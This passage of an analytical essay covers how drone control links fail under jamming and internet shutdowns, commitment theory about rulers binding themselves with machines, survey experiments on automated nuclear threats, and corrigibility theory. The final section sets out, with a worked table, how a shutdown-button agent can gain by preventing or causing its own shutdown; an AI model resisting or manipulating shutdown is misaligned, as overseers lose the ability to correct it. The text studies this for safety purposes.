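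National spectrum rules also stop at the border, so American regulators cannot seize a jammer in Mexico that disrupts radios in the United States. Within the country, a ban on jammers will do little to deter people who are already committing serious crimes. DroneXL (2025) reported a Department of Homeland Security warning that criminals had jammed police communications during home invasions and bank robberies in Florida, Texas and Virginia.

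These reports show that criminals use jammers, but not how often police drones fail as a result. The head of the Border Patrol's union called the border alert a "knee-jerk reaction" to something the agency should already have been watching for. When an unarmed surveillance drone is jammed, its operator usually loses only the drone and its pictures, which is not a strong reason to let software make decisions about force.

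### Mali's jammers and the rebels' cables

Mali's government and its Russian allies have jammers, but jamming cannot break the link to a fibre-optic drone. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg-led separatist group, has such drones, according to Lawfare. In April 2026 the FLA used drones to attack a government position at Aguelhok that had jamming equipment. Analysts cited in Africa Defense Forum's *Malian Insurgents Attack with Drones* (2026) suggested that these drones were fibre-optic.

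The rebels controlled their own link to the drones, and the government's jammers did not block it. The analysts inferred partly from this failure that the drones were fibre-optic, but the jammers could also have been switched off, broken or tuned to the wrong frequencies. The explanation is still plausible, since the Policy Center for the New South counts fibre-optic drones among the weapons that armed groups now use in the region.

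Africa Defense Forum's *Africa Corps Adds Drones in Mali* (2026) recounts that drone attacks on positions at Aguelhok and Anéfis preceded the government's loss of the northern town of Kidal that month. The FLA also attacked alongside an al-Qaeda affiliate and reportedly had foreign help, so the drones were not the only cause. allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026) cites a CNN report that about fifteen Ukrainian drone specialists were working with the FLA, including one who said he coordinated its operations remotely. The insurgents also filmed and posted their own strikes. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes one that narrowly missed a jet at an airfield but hit three men. As in Ukraine, posted videos are a poor guide to how often the drones miss.

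Mali's government may still license the radio spectrum in the north, but its licences have little effect in places its forces cannot hold. In June, Africa Corps, the Russian force supporting the government, was planning a drone-jamming station at Kayes in western Mali, according to Africa Intelligence's *Moscow reinforces security footprint* (2026). The station could be useful against the many radio-controlled drones in the region.

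### An enemy on the home network

A foreign state that can use a government's network may not need to break it. The Security Service of Ukraine says it destroyed 41 aircraft in Operation Spiderweb, its drone raid on Russian airbases on 1 June 2025. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) found damaged or destroyed aircraft at four of the five targeted bases.

The drones may well have received their commands through Russian mobile networks. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* summarises a study that found 4G coverage near the bases and video that suggested 4G control. The video is the better evidence, because coverage shows only that the method was possible. A more detailed account, in which each drone carried a 4G modem connected to a small computer, comes from a Russian source on Telegram, according to PolicyTracker. Ukraine's security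 service says that its operators gathered at a control point, which is consistent with a long-distance link but does not show what kind of link it was.

If these accounts are right, Russian companies carried the orders for an attack on Russian bombers. The attack did not require any network failure, because Russia controlled the network but apparently could not tell the attackers' traffic from anyone else's in time. Ukraine has a similar problem. *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update June 11, 2025* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that the Russian V2U drone has a modem that works with Ukrainian SIM cards.

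Russia responded by shutting down mobile internet far more often. The Insider and a Russian monitoring project counted 39 shutdowns in May 2025 and 161 in the first 18 days of June, a rise from 1.3 to 8.9 a day. By late September 2026, 59 Russian regions were reporting restrictions, according to *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026).

The shutdowns' effect on drones is uncertain. The Russian cyberlawyer Sarkis Darbinyan told Antoniuk that they reduce attacks "to some extent", but that attacks have increased over two years of shutdowns. The increase does not prove that shutdowns fail, because even more drones might have got through without them. Bob Tollast of RUSI calls them "quite a desperate tactic" in NBC News' *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026). He points out that the government has to black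 out large areas, while many Ukrainian drones can navigate in several ways. A shutdown removes only one possible link and gives Ukraine another reason to build drones that can operate without one.

### Shutdowns that reach the state's own machines

A police drone that gets its orders over a public phone network loses contact when the government shuts that network down. Russia tries to limit the disruption from shutdowns with a "whitelist" of approved services that should keep working. Voice calls and Wi-Fi were also to stay available during restrictions in central Moscow in October 2026, according to Antoniuk's *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (2026).

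The exemptions have not worked reliably. *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026) reports that in late July Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, would not load on any of the four biggest mobile networks during restrictions. The emergency ministry's app is on the whitelist, but its alerts, including drone warnings, may not arrive during these anti-drone restrictions because they rely on Google servers that are not on the list. State purchases of landline telephones tripled in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026).

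A police drone could have similar hidden dependencies. Suppose it needs ten online services, such as a login server, a map server and a video relay, and each has a 95% chance of working during a shutdown. If failures are independent, all ten will work about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that someone must constantly update a large whitelist as companies change their addresses and hosting, and that any delay causes disruption.

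Better filtering could make it harder for the state's own drones to use mobile networks. Aris reports that the head of the mobile operator VimpelCom proposed keeping full access for subscribers whom an operator can confidently identify as people rather than drone software. Such a filter would also block a police drone unless the operator made an exception for it. An enemy who captured the drone might then be able to use that exception.

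Iran's shutdown went much further. On 8 January 2026, according to Filter Watch, the authorities cut international traffic, the domestic network, mobile phones, landlines and even the privileged SIM cards that normally have unrestricted access. Yet Filter Watch also reports that privileged cards kept officials online and that state-aligned news outlets went on posting abroad. The authorities probably cut most privileged lines at first but kept or soon restored some for a small group. About 3% of the Iranian devices tested by one monitoring project still responded. A drone force that relied on these networks would have lost contact with all its machines except any on the few exempted connections.

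Small drones can avoid this problem with a direct radio link to a nearby pilot, but the pilot then has to be close to the crowd, under a local officer's supervision. A ruler who distrusts local officers and wants to run the whole force from the capital needs a long-distance link, which a shutdown can cut unless the link runs on separate equipment.

The effects of a future shutdown could be harder to contain. In September 2026, Iran's deputy communications minister said that if Starlink became widespread, the government would have to cut electricity instead of the internet in a crisis. Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, interprets this mainly as an attempt to discourage people from buying Starlink terminals. A power cut would stop banks, hospitals and much of the state's own work, while terminals with batteries might stay online. It would also stop the state's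 drone chargers and radio masts once their backup power ran out.

### Operators with a veto

Iran's government controlled some of the internet infrastructure directly, but Bloomberg's sources said it needed the phone company Irancell to switch off the domestic mobile network for its January shutdown. Irancell had about 70 million active SIM cards, or 42% of the market. Its chief executive, Alireza Rafiei, took about two hours to block phone calls after receiving the order. The company's state-backed shareholders then replaced him with a military veteran.

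Accounts of the delay differ. A cybersecurity expert quoted in L'Orient Today's *Internet in Iran* put it at an hour to an hour and a half. The Iranian news agency Fars said that Irancell had disobeyed orders, according to CTV News' *CEO of Iranian telecom operator fired for failing to block internet*. Filter Watch's industry sources described a disagreement about how to carry out the blackout, not a refusal, so Rafiei may have been less defiant than the headlines suggest. In every account, the order had to pass through someone who could delay it.

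Whoever runs the network has a similar veto over machines that depend on it. Two hours is longer than most small drones can fly on one battery, so even a brief refusal could disable a patrol at a decisive moment. But if the machines properly check who sent each order, the network operator can only block the ruler's commands, not issue its own.

The strength of the veto depends on whether the ruler needs every operator or just one. A national shutdown needs all of them, because people can keep talking on any network that stays up. A drone with several SIM cards needs only one working network. If each operator independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chances of failure are:

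| Number of operators | National shutdown fails | Drone loses every network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |

A ruler with several independent network operators would find it harder to shut down the country's communications but easier to keep drones connected. Merging the operators would make a shutdown easier and the drones' connection less reliable. The 10% figure is invented, and real operators are rarely independent, since they may share masts, power supplies or a state-owned gateway. Their decisions may also depend on what happens to the first executive who refuses an order.

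Foreign operators are harder to replace. Iran could install a new chief executive at Irancell within weeks, but Russia could not do the same at SpaceX when the company blocked Russian forces' Starlink terminals in February 2026.

Mali's government has given a foreign partner even more power. Africa Corps runs the country's long-range drone war with Russian Geran and Lancet drones, according to Military Africa's *Africa Corps runs Mali’s long-range drone war with Russian systems* (2026). The government therefore depends less on its own soldiers and more on Russian ones, who can refuse a mission as well as block a signal. Their aims seem to match the government's for now, since they increased their air strikes after the insurgents' gains in April, as Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (2026) reports. If Moscow withdrew its crews, Mali would still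 have the Turkish drones its army owns but could lose the Russian ones.

### Other reasons to want autonomy

A government with an unbreakable link to its drones might still want onboard autonomy so that it could employ fewer operators. A police force that kept 200 drones in the air around the clock, with one pilot each, would need 600 pilots a day working in three eight-hour shifts, or 840 on the payroll if each worked five days a week. If software let one person supervise ten drones, the force would need only 84 people.

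The wish to save soldiers explains the Gaza barrier better than jamming does. The barrier let the Israeli army guard the border with fewer troops, and the army chose to rely on it while its communication links were working well. The guns were remote-controlled, so the case is not evidence of a demand for autonomy.

A ruler might also want autonomy because a pilot can refuse to fire. With 84 supervisors instead of 840 pilots, fewer people could refuse, though each refusal would matter more. Iran offers little evidence of this motive, because its government could evidently still rely on loyal people instead of machines. In January 2026 it found enough people willing to shoot, and it reportedly responded to a slow executive by appointing a military man. Some officers may have refused without the public hearing of it, and a government can fear refusals that have not happened yet.

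Government purchases could help distinguish these motives. Police who worry mainly about jamming would want drones that can navigate and fly home without a link, especially near borders and in cartel territory. Police who mainly want to save labour would want drones that one person can supervise in large numbers over quiet areas. The clearest sign that a ruler feared refusals would be weapons that need no human approval to fire on a crowd, even where the link is excellent. None of these cases includes such a weapon, and a ruler who bought one might lose some of his ability to restrain it.

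Few documented cases involve a government using armed machines against its own citizens. The Iranian drones and the American border drones were for surveillance, Israel's guns faced people outside its borders, and Mali is in a civil war. Haiti comes closer, because its authorities have attacked gangs with explosive drones since 2025. But those gangs are heavily armed and hold much of the capital, so the campaign resembles the war in Mali more than the policing of a protest.

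The claim that link vulnerability matters little against unarmed crowds is largely an inference from surveillance drones operating over short radio distances. Arming the drones could weaken that claim, since protesters and their foreign supporters would have much more reason to obtain jammers. Losing contact would also matter more, because an armed drone would carry out its preset response to a lost link above a crowded street, whereas police usually lose only a video feed when a surveillance drone loses its link.

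## Theory and experiments on enforcers that bind their own rulers

A ruler who cannot change a standing order he has given to machines has, in one sense, lost control of them. This is usually a defect, but it can help him in bargaining, because people who know he cannot change the order have no reason to wait for him to do so.

### Threats that nobody can withdraw

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His main example is a house that is worth $20,000 to a buyer. If the buyer merely says that he will pay no more than $16,000, a seller who knows the true figure can ignore him. But if the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with someone else, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then a price of $18,000 would cost him $23,000 and he would walk away. The seller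 therefore has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

The bet is a commitment device, a way for someone to give up in advance the freedom to break a promise or withdraw a threat. Schelling also described a negotiator who sends a final offer by messenger from so far away that no new instructions can arrive before the deadline. A machine without a link is in much the same position, except that a messenger might still use his own judgement.

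In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme version of this idea, a doomsday machine. A computer connected to enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth would set them off automatically if an enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn thought the machine would be frightening and persuasive, but he rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill too many people. The Soviet Perimeter system was much less automatic, since the leadership had to switch it on and officers probably stayed in the launch decision.

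Schelling was also wary of automatic threats. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he described a 1959 meeting where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told an American visitor that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically". Khrushchev's colleagues repeated the last word in chorus. Schelling doubted that the United States should rely on such a ritual. He accepted that it could make sense for a country to bind itself to carry out a threat, but only if the other side understood the consequences and had control over itself.

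The second condition is hard to meet when a ruler threatens his own subjects. Suppose he announces that armed drones will fire on any gathering of more than 50 people in the capital's main square, and that nobody can call them off. A foreign government can decide not to send tanks, but nobody in a crowd controls how many others turn up. A broken-down metro line could put 200 commuters in the square. The ruler's enemies could also lure people there in order to cause a massacre and discredit him.

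A vaguer rule would not help much. Schelling pointed out that a threat is most credible when it leaves little room for discretion and so is tied to something visible, such as carrying a weapon, even if the real concern is using one. The 50-person rule is clear because it depends only on how many people gather, but that also makes it dangerous, because a funeral can trigger it as well as a revolt.

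Smaller penalties are easier to defend. Schelling noted that rioters may not believe a tank crew's threat to use machine guns, and that armies had therefore fitted some tanks with a bumper that automatically gives a mild electric shock. People believe this threat because the shock does so little harm, which also makes a mistake by the device much easier to accept.

### Why an all-powerful ruler has trouble buying loyalty

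A ruler also needs people to believe his promises. Schelling observed that a company's legal privileges include the "right" to be sued. This right helps the company borrow, because few people would lend money to a company they could never take to court. Supporters and lenders know they can't sue a ruler who stands above the law, so they have less reason to trust his promises.

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A ruler collects the income of an island and faces challengers who arrive at random. To beat them he needs captains, who bear the cost of each battle and receive their pay afterwards. If *c* is a captain's cost per battle, λ the average number of challengers a year, δ the annual rate at which people discount the future and *p* the chance of winning, then the lowest yearly pay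 for which a captain will fight is

pay = c(δ + λ) ÷ p

A larger force has a better chance of winning, so each captain will accept less, but only if he believes the ruler is keeping his promises to all the other captains.

Some invented numbers show where this belief breaks down. Let the island yield 100 a year, with one challenger every five years on average, a discount rate of 5% and a cost of 7.5 per captain per battle. The ruler and his rivals each have ten captains. In Myerson's formula for the chance of winning, extra captains bring somewhat more than proportional strength (an exponent of 1.5 here), and equal forces win half the time. Each captain then needs 3.75 a year. The value of the ruler's position, counting all his expected future income, is

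value = income he keeps each year ÷ (δ + λ − λp)

| What the ruler does after a victory | Income he keeps | Chance of beating the next challenger | Value of his position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays all ten captains | 62.5 | 50% | 417 |
| Secretly stops paying two | 70 | 42% | 420 |
| Betrays one openly and loses all ten | 100 | 0% | 400 |

If the captains never talk to each other, the ruler gains slightly by cheating two of them. The captains can work this out in advance, so he cannot credibly promise to keep ten. If he instead gathers them in a court, where one captain's complaint makes all of them desert, cheating leaves him with 400 instead of 417, so he pays and they can trust him. Myerson proves that an absolute ruler would always do better with more captains than he can credibly keep, and concludes that a strong leader needs a court that could bring him down.

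Obedient machines can undermine that court. Suppose the ruler acquires an unmanned force that fights as well as twenty captains and costs almost nothing to run, while his rivals still have ten captains each. If he stops paying all his captains, he still wins about 74% of his battles, and his position is worth 978. If he keeps his ten captains as well, he wins about 84%, but his position is worth only 944, even at the lowest pay they would accept. The captains can still complain to each other, but the threat that they will all leave no longer deters him. His promises are therefore less credible because the machines make him harder to overthrow.

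A ruler with unmanned forces may no longer need captains, but he will probably still need lenders, engineers and foreign allies. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, examines how the revolution of 1688 changed lending to the English crown. Earlier kings had forced their subjects to lend, stopped repayments and dismissed inconvenient judges, so people lent reluctantly and at high rates. After the revolution, Parliament controlled taxation and could block a default, and the king could borrow far more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

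Other changes contributed, including the founding of the Bank of England and a war that required heavy borrowing. The political scientist David Stasavage later added that a rule against default does not guarantee that the government can raise enough tax to pay. Machines could likewise stop a ruler from raiding the treasury, but they could not raise the revenue needed to repay lenders.

### Promises that machines enforce

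Rulers usually bind themselves in ways that give power to other people. Myerson's *Capitalist Investment and Political Liberalization* (2008) describes the resulting tradeoff, in which liberalization reassures investors and raises revenue but also increases the ruler's risk of losing office. Meng's *Accessing the State* makes the stronger claim that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to the state and so strengthen possible challengers.

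Machines that carry out fixed instructions seem to offer a way around this. They could release a captain's pay on the agreed date and protect an investor's factory from seizure, even if the ruler ordered otherwise. He would gain some of the trust that a court brings without gathering his most powerful supporters where they could plot against him. The same machines could enforce his threats against subjects, so one technology would make both his promises and his threats credible.

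The guarantee could also outlast the ruler. An heir can cancel a dead king's promises, so supporters value them less. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI would remove several of the reasons regimes change. Such systems do not age, and people could store many copies of a detailed statement of almost any goals and compare them to correct errors. If an institution run by such systems could also defend itself against all rivals, they think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more.

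That conclusion assumes that the AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intended and that no outside power can defeat them. Both are large assumptions, and nothing in the present record of drones supports either. But a guarantee far shorter than a million years can still change the calculations of a ruler's supporters. Even one that outlives him by 20 years lets a captain's children count on the pension during that time.

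The parties are more likely to notice a fault early in an automated promise than in an automated threat. A threat that works is never carried out, so a fault in it can stay hidden for years and first appear as a massacre. Machines have to carry out a successful promise repeatedly, which gives the parties more chances to notice a fault before it does much harm, although noticing it helps only if somebody can correct it.

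### When binding stops paying

Suppose an ally can help a ruler in return for a promise. The ruler gets 3 without the help, 6 if he accepts it and keeps his promise, and 10 if he accepts it and breaks his promise. If the ruler is free to choose, the ally expects him to take the 10 and doesn't help, so the ruler gets 3. If machines will keep the promise whatever he orders, the ally helps and the ruler gets 6, so he is better off without the option of breaking his promise.

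The rule can also turn out to be a terrible one. The ruler may have promised the ally a province's grain, for instance, and then the harvest fails. If *s* is the chance of a shock that makes following the rule cost him 20, then

value of binding = 6(1 − s) − 20s = 6 − 26s

Binding beats the 3 he would get without trust only if *s* is below 3/26, or about 11.5%. At a 5% chance of a shock, binding is worth 4.7, and at 20% it is worth only 0.8. If the shock caused a loss of 200 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to about 1.5%, so a rule that could cause a war or a famine needs to be almost certain never to misfire.

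A ruler who will need his ally again may not need a machine to make him keep his promise. Suppose breaking the promise earns him 10 in the first round and 3 in each later round, while keeping it earns him 6 every round. He then gains by keeping it whenever the chance of another round is above 4/7, or about 57%. Machine enforcement is therefore most valuable to a ruler who is old, ill or close to losing power, but he may have too little time left to build it.

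A permanent promise can also do the ruler more harm than good. Suppose that each year brings a 2% chance of a lasting change, after which the rule loses him 20 a year. The chance that this has happened is 11.4% by the sixth year and 13.2% by the seventh. On average, the promise benefits him in each of the first six years and harms him in each year after that. If it lasts twelve years, he can expect to do worse in total than if he had never made it. He would do best with a promise that expired after six years, for much the same reason that a weapon without a link should have a time limit.

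### What British voters and MPs made of an automated threat

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, asked British people about a hypothetical fully automatic nuclear force, since researchers have had no real announcement of one to study. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. All participants first read that President Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. They then read a second version, in which he explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Some participants were told that Putin kept the final decision, and others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the forbidden attack.

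The researchers ran the experiment three times. In the first two runs, each person saw only one kind of explicit threat, while the Members of Parliament in the third saw both, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

| Participants | Nuclear use seen as more likely if NATO attacks | More opposition to attacking | Accidental launch seen as more likely |
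|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No clear difference | Yes, by about 9 points in support for attacking | No clear difference |

In the first group, 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11% for the threat under Putin's control. The second experiment left out a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might well include an override. In that experiment, the effect on people's willingness to back down was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This fits Schelling's theory that a threat loses force when its target sees that the threatener could still back out, but the results might also differ because the second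 experiment used different people at a different time.

The MPs' answers fit the theory less well. Schelling argued that people back down from an automated threat because they think it is more likely to be carried out. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases, yet roughly ten fewer of the 117 supported defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. They tested neither explanation. Even in the first public experiment, perceived credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of the effect on willingness to back down.

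Making the threat explicit raised the perceived chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. Among the first 800 participants, the share who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35% after the vague warning to 56% after an explicit threat, whether or not it was automated. Among MPs, the average estimated chance rose by 3.6 points when Putin made the threat explicit, and automation added only about 0.6. A ruler could therefore get most of the benefit by stating the threat openly, without giving up the power to change his mind.

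Explicit threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. They made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not clearly make these reactions worse, perhaps because an explicit nuclear threat had already alarmed people about as much as the questions could measure.

The experiments are good evidence of how people first react to a written scenario, but much weaker evidence of how governments would act in a real crisis, where they have advisers, allies and their own nuclear weapons. The experiments also tested only threats, not promises. An experiment on promises could ask investors how much they would lend to an autocrat if a court, a reputation or a machine guaranteed repayment.

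### A wargame in which autonomy was a signal

RAND, the American research institute, ran a wargame for its 2020 study *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game was set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance it, and all sides had autonomous weapons. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, which is a mild version of giving up the ability to hold back.

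An account of the game from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation suggests that this signal achieved little. During exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands, the American and Japanese players set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous. The Chinese side watched, then responded elsewhere by blockading Japan. Its AI sent one destroyer to close one port. The American players could not understand the purpose of the move, and the blockade failed.

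China then began unrestricted submarine operations, and an unmanned Japanese cargo ship sank. When Japan and the United States sent unmanned aircraft to hunt submarines, China shot them down. Nobody had died yet, and the Chinese players may have thought that destroying machines carried little risk. The other side responded by sinking a crewed submarine. China retaliated with a large missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew out of range.

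Yuna Wong, who led the study, recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". She also said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. RAND concluded that manned weapons may deter better than unmanned ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

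A threat that fails to deter is a serious problem for an irrevocable enforcer. Schelling noted that both sides then usually want a way out, because carrying out the threat no longer gains anything. Finding one requires somebody to recognise a concession that does not quite match the original demand. A machine with fixed instructions would carry out the threat unless its programmer had foreseen that particular concession.

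The game was played only once, and no one played the same crisis with ordinary weapons for comparison. It can show how a chain of misunderstandings might develop, but not how likely one is. Most of the machines in it were also still under some human direction, so it is better evidence about confusing signals than about fully binding ones.

### The problem of the hidden override

Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the automatic system was switched on. A real ruler would have to persuade people of this himself. Schelling called it a needless surrender of flexibility to make a commitment that the other side cannot see, since the ruler bears all its risks and gets no concession in return.

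The ruler also has a strong reason to cheat. In the example with the ally, a ruler who appears bound but has a secret override gets 10 instead of 6. Every ruler would like one, so every ally should suspect one. Suppose the ally gains 2 if the ruler keeps the promise, loses 4 if he breaks it and gets nothing without a deal. If *q* is the chance that the ruler has an override and uses it, the ally should help only if

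2(1 − q) > 4q

which means that *q* must be below one third. An ally who stands to lose 40 instead of 4 would need *q* to be below about 5%. The more someone has to lose by trusting the ruler, the better the proof has to be.

Inspecting the software offers little reassurance here, as with a drone's time limit. A machine with no receiver would be more convincing, since inspectors can look for an antenna. But they would have to check every machine. The ruler could also keep a second force elsewhere to destroy the first, so the ally would have to believe that the machines could withstand the ruler's other forces, which is much harder than checking one device.

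Publishing the instructions would help convince the ally, but opponents can exploit a known trigger just as they can exploit a known default for lost contact. Schelling noted that even when humans make the threats, an opponent may proceed in small steps so that no single step justifies the full response.

Two rulers can also bind themselves at the same time. In one of Schelling's examples, the parties bargain by letter, and each signs a final offer before the other's arrives. Both are then committed to incompatible positions. Two armed forces with irrevocable orders to hold the same island would be similarly committed, and neither government could prevent the fight by giving way.

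### The people who write and repair the rule

Someone has to turn a ruler's promise into instructions for the machines, and later replace batteries, fix faults and adapt the machines to new equipment. Anyone who can change the instructions in effect holds an override. Schelling saw the same weakness in his house example, where the seller could offer the other party to the bet a small sum to release the buyer. The ruler's engineers could likewise release him from his promise, and he can threaten them as well as pay them.

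Requiring several approvals makes secret changes harder. Suppose 20 engineers can each authorise an update, and each has a 1% chance a year of giving in to a bribe or a threat. If one approval is enough, the chance of an improper change is about 18% a year. If the machines require three, it falls to about 0.1%. But this assumes that the engineers give in independently, and a ruler who can arrest one of them can probably arrest three. Requiring several approvals works much better if some of the engineers live abroad or answer to the ally. This is an example of Meng's point that a real constraint gives power to someone else.

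The people who write the rule can also build their own mistakes into it. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American nuclear first strike. Officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to a war scare in 1983. If the program had controlled missiles, it would have treated the officials' prejudice as a binding instruction.

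In the same year, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles, correctly judged it to be a computer error and did not report it as an attack. An automatic system with the same sensors and a simple rule could have launched. This is one case, and an officer can also judge wrongly, but it shows what a ruler gives up when he removes every point at which someone might hesitate. Johnson, a specialist in nuclear strategy, argues that even AI tools that only advise commanders would be destabilizing, because they would replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition.

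A perfectly enforced bad rule can be worse than no enforcement. The Mercatus Center's *Institutional Transition and the Problem of Credible Commitment* makes this point about economic reform, where the content of a commitment matters even more than the ability to make one. The point applies with more force to machines, because people who enforce a bad law can stall, and officials who see that a famine has made a grain contract deadly can look for an excuse to suspend it.

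### Who should be able to release the ruler

Schelling's distinction between threats and promises suggests a partial solution. A threat is weak if its target can obtain a release, but a promise exists for the benefit of the person who receives it, so that person can safely hold the power to cancel it. In the grain example, the machines could accept a change if the ally agreed to it. The ruler could not break the promise alone, but the ruler and the ally together could drop a rule that had become disastrous.

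The ally might demand high compensation for a release. Suppose that a release returns both sides to the position without a deal, so that the ruler gets 3 instead of losing 20 and the ally gives up a gain of 2. If the ally asks for only 2 in compensation, the ruler ends up with 1, and binding is worth 6 − 5s, where s is the chance of a shock. Binding is then better for the ruler than no deal if that chance is below 60%. If the ally demands 22, the ruler ends up with −19, and the threshold falls to 12%, only slightly higher than with no release. The parties could agree on the compensation in advance or let a court set it.

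This does not work for promises to a large and changing group, such as all future investors or every citizen, because nobody can collect everyone's consent. Law instead gives certain people the authority to change a rule for everybody, through a procedure that the ruler does not control alone.

A machine bound to a ruler personally carries out his latest genuine order. It can carry out his threats faster and more reliably, but it cannot guarantee his promises, because he can order it to break them. When he dies, someone has to inherit his authority, or the machine is left with his last instructions.

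A machine bound to law would check orders against a legal text that also limits the ruler. If the text protected an investor's property, the machine would not help seize it, even on the ruler's order. This arrangement is closer to the one North and Weingast described in England, where the king's promises became more believable because Parliament and the courts could stop him. It could also survive a change of ruler without anyone handing over a personal key.

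Laws contain words such as "emergency", "reasonable" and "lawful owner", and someone has to decide what they mean in a particular case. If the ruler decides, he can interpret any promise so that it no longer binds him. If the original programmer decides in advance, the machine will apply that reading to cases the programmer never considered. Leaving the decision to judges avoids both problems, but the machines then need a link to the judges, and whoever controls or impersonates the judges gains influence over the machines.

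English law also worked partly because Parliament could amend it. A text that nobody could change would have kept many rules that later generations found cruel or useless. Letting a legislature amend the machines' instructions reduces this risk, but a ruler who fills the legislature with his supporters can legally rewrite the instructions. Requiring the consent of several bodies, or a year's delay before a change takes effect, would make this harder but would also slow the response to emergencies such as famine.

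A law can entrench a terrible bargain. If it makes one family's rule permanent, machines bound to it would defend that family against every later majority. They might do so more reliably than machines bound to a person, who could at least abdicate. How much a society can recover from such a mistake depends on whether the machines accept amendments and can recognise a genuine one, which is the central difficulty of corrigibility.

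## Theory of machines that accept correction but resist hijacking

A machine that can receive corrections from its rightful controller can also receive them from an impostor. Removing the receiver blocks orders from both. Checking who sent each order keeps out most impostors, but no check is perfect, so a designer still has to decide how the machine should handle an order that may be forged.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and counts an inability to change those goals as one way of losing control. By this definition, a ruler who removes his drones' receivers to keep hijackers out loses control of the drones, even though no one else gains it.

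### The shutdown button

The theory of corrigibility began with a different worry, that a capable machine might itself resist correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four minimum conditions for a corrigible system:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
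- It preserves their ability to correct it, including in any new systems it builds.

An unmanned force that met the third condition would try to restore a lost link. Under the fourth, a drone that directed other drones would have to pass a stop order on to them.

These conditions assume that the machine knows who its programmers are. Nayebi (2026) restates the basic requirement as shutting down willingly if the button is pressed, whoever presses it. That works if the button is in a locked room, but if the machine is shut down by a radio command, an enemy may be able to send it too.

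Soares and colleagues tried to write a goal that would make a machine treat its shutdown button properly. The machine scores points for its normal task while the button is unpressed, and gets a fixed reward for shutting down once somebody presses it. They proved that the machine can gain by preventing the press if the shutdown reward is too low, or by causing the press if it is too high.

Suppose that the normal task is worth 10 and the controller has a 20% chance of pressing the button. By spending 1 point of its task score, the machine can cut that chance to zero or raise it to 90%. Its average scores are:

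| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Prevents the press | Causes the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 9 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 9.6 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 18.9 |

With these invented numbers, the machine leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 5 and about 10.1. The range narrows as manipulation takes fewer points off the machine's score. If it took none off, only a reward of exactly 10 would remove both incentives, because the machine would then score the same whether or not anyone pressed the button.

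A machine with such a balanced goal has no reason to resist the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Its expected score would stay the same if an enemy broke the receiver or replaced the controller's orders with forged ones, so indifference does not protect against hijacking.

Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the machine would still have a reason to look for tricks the penalties did not cover. They compared such penalties to a cooling element fitted in a toaster that burns bread. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

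### Why an unsure machine waits for permission

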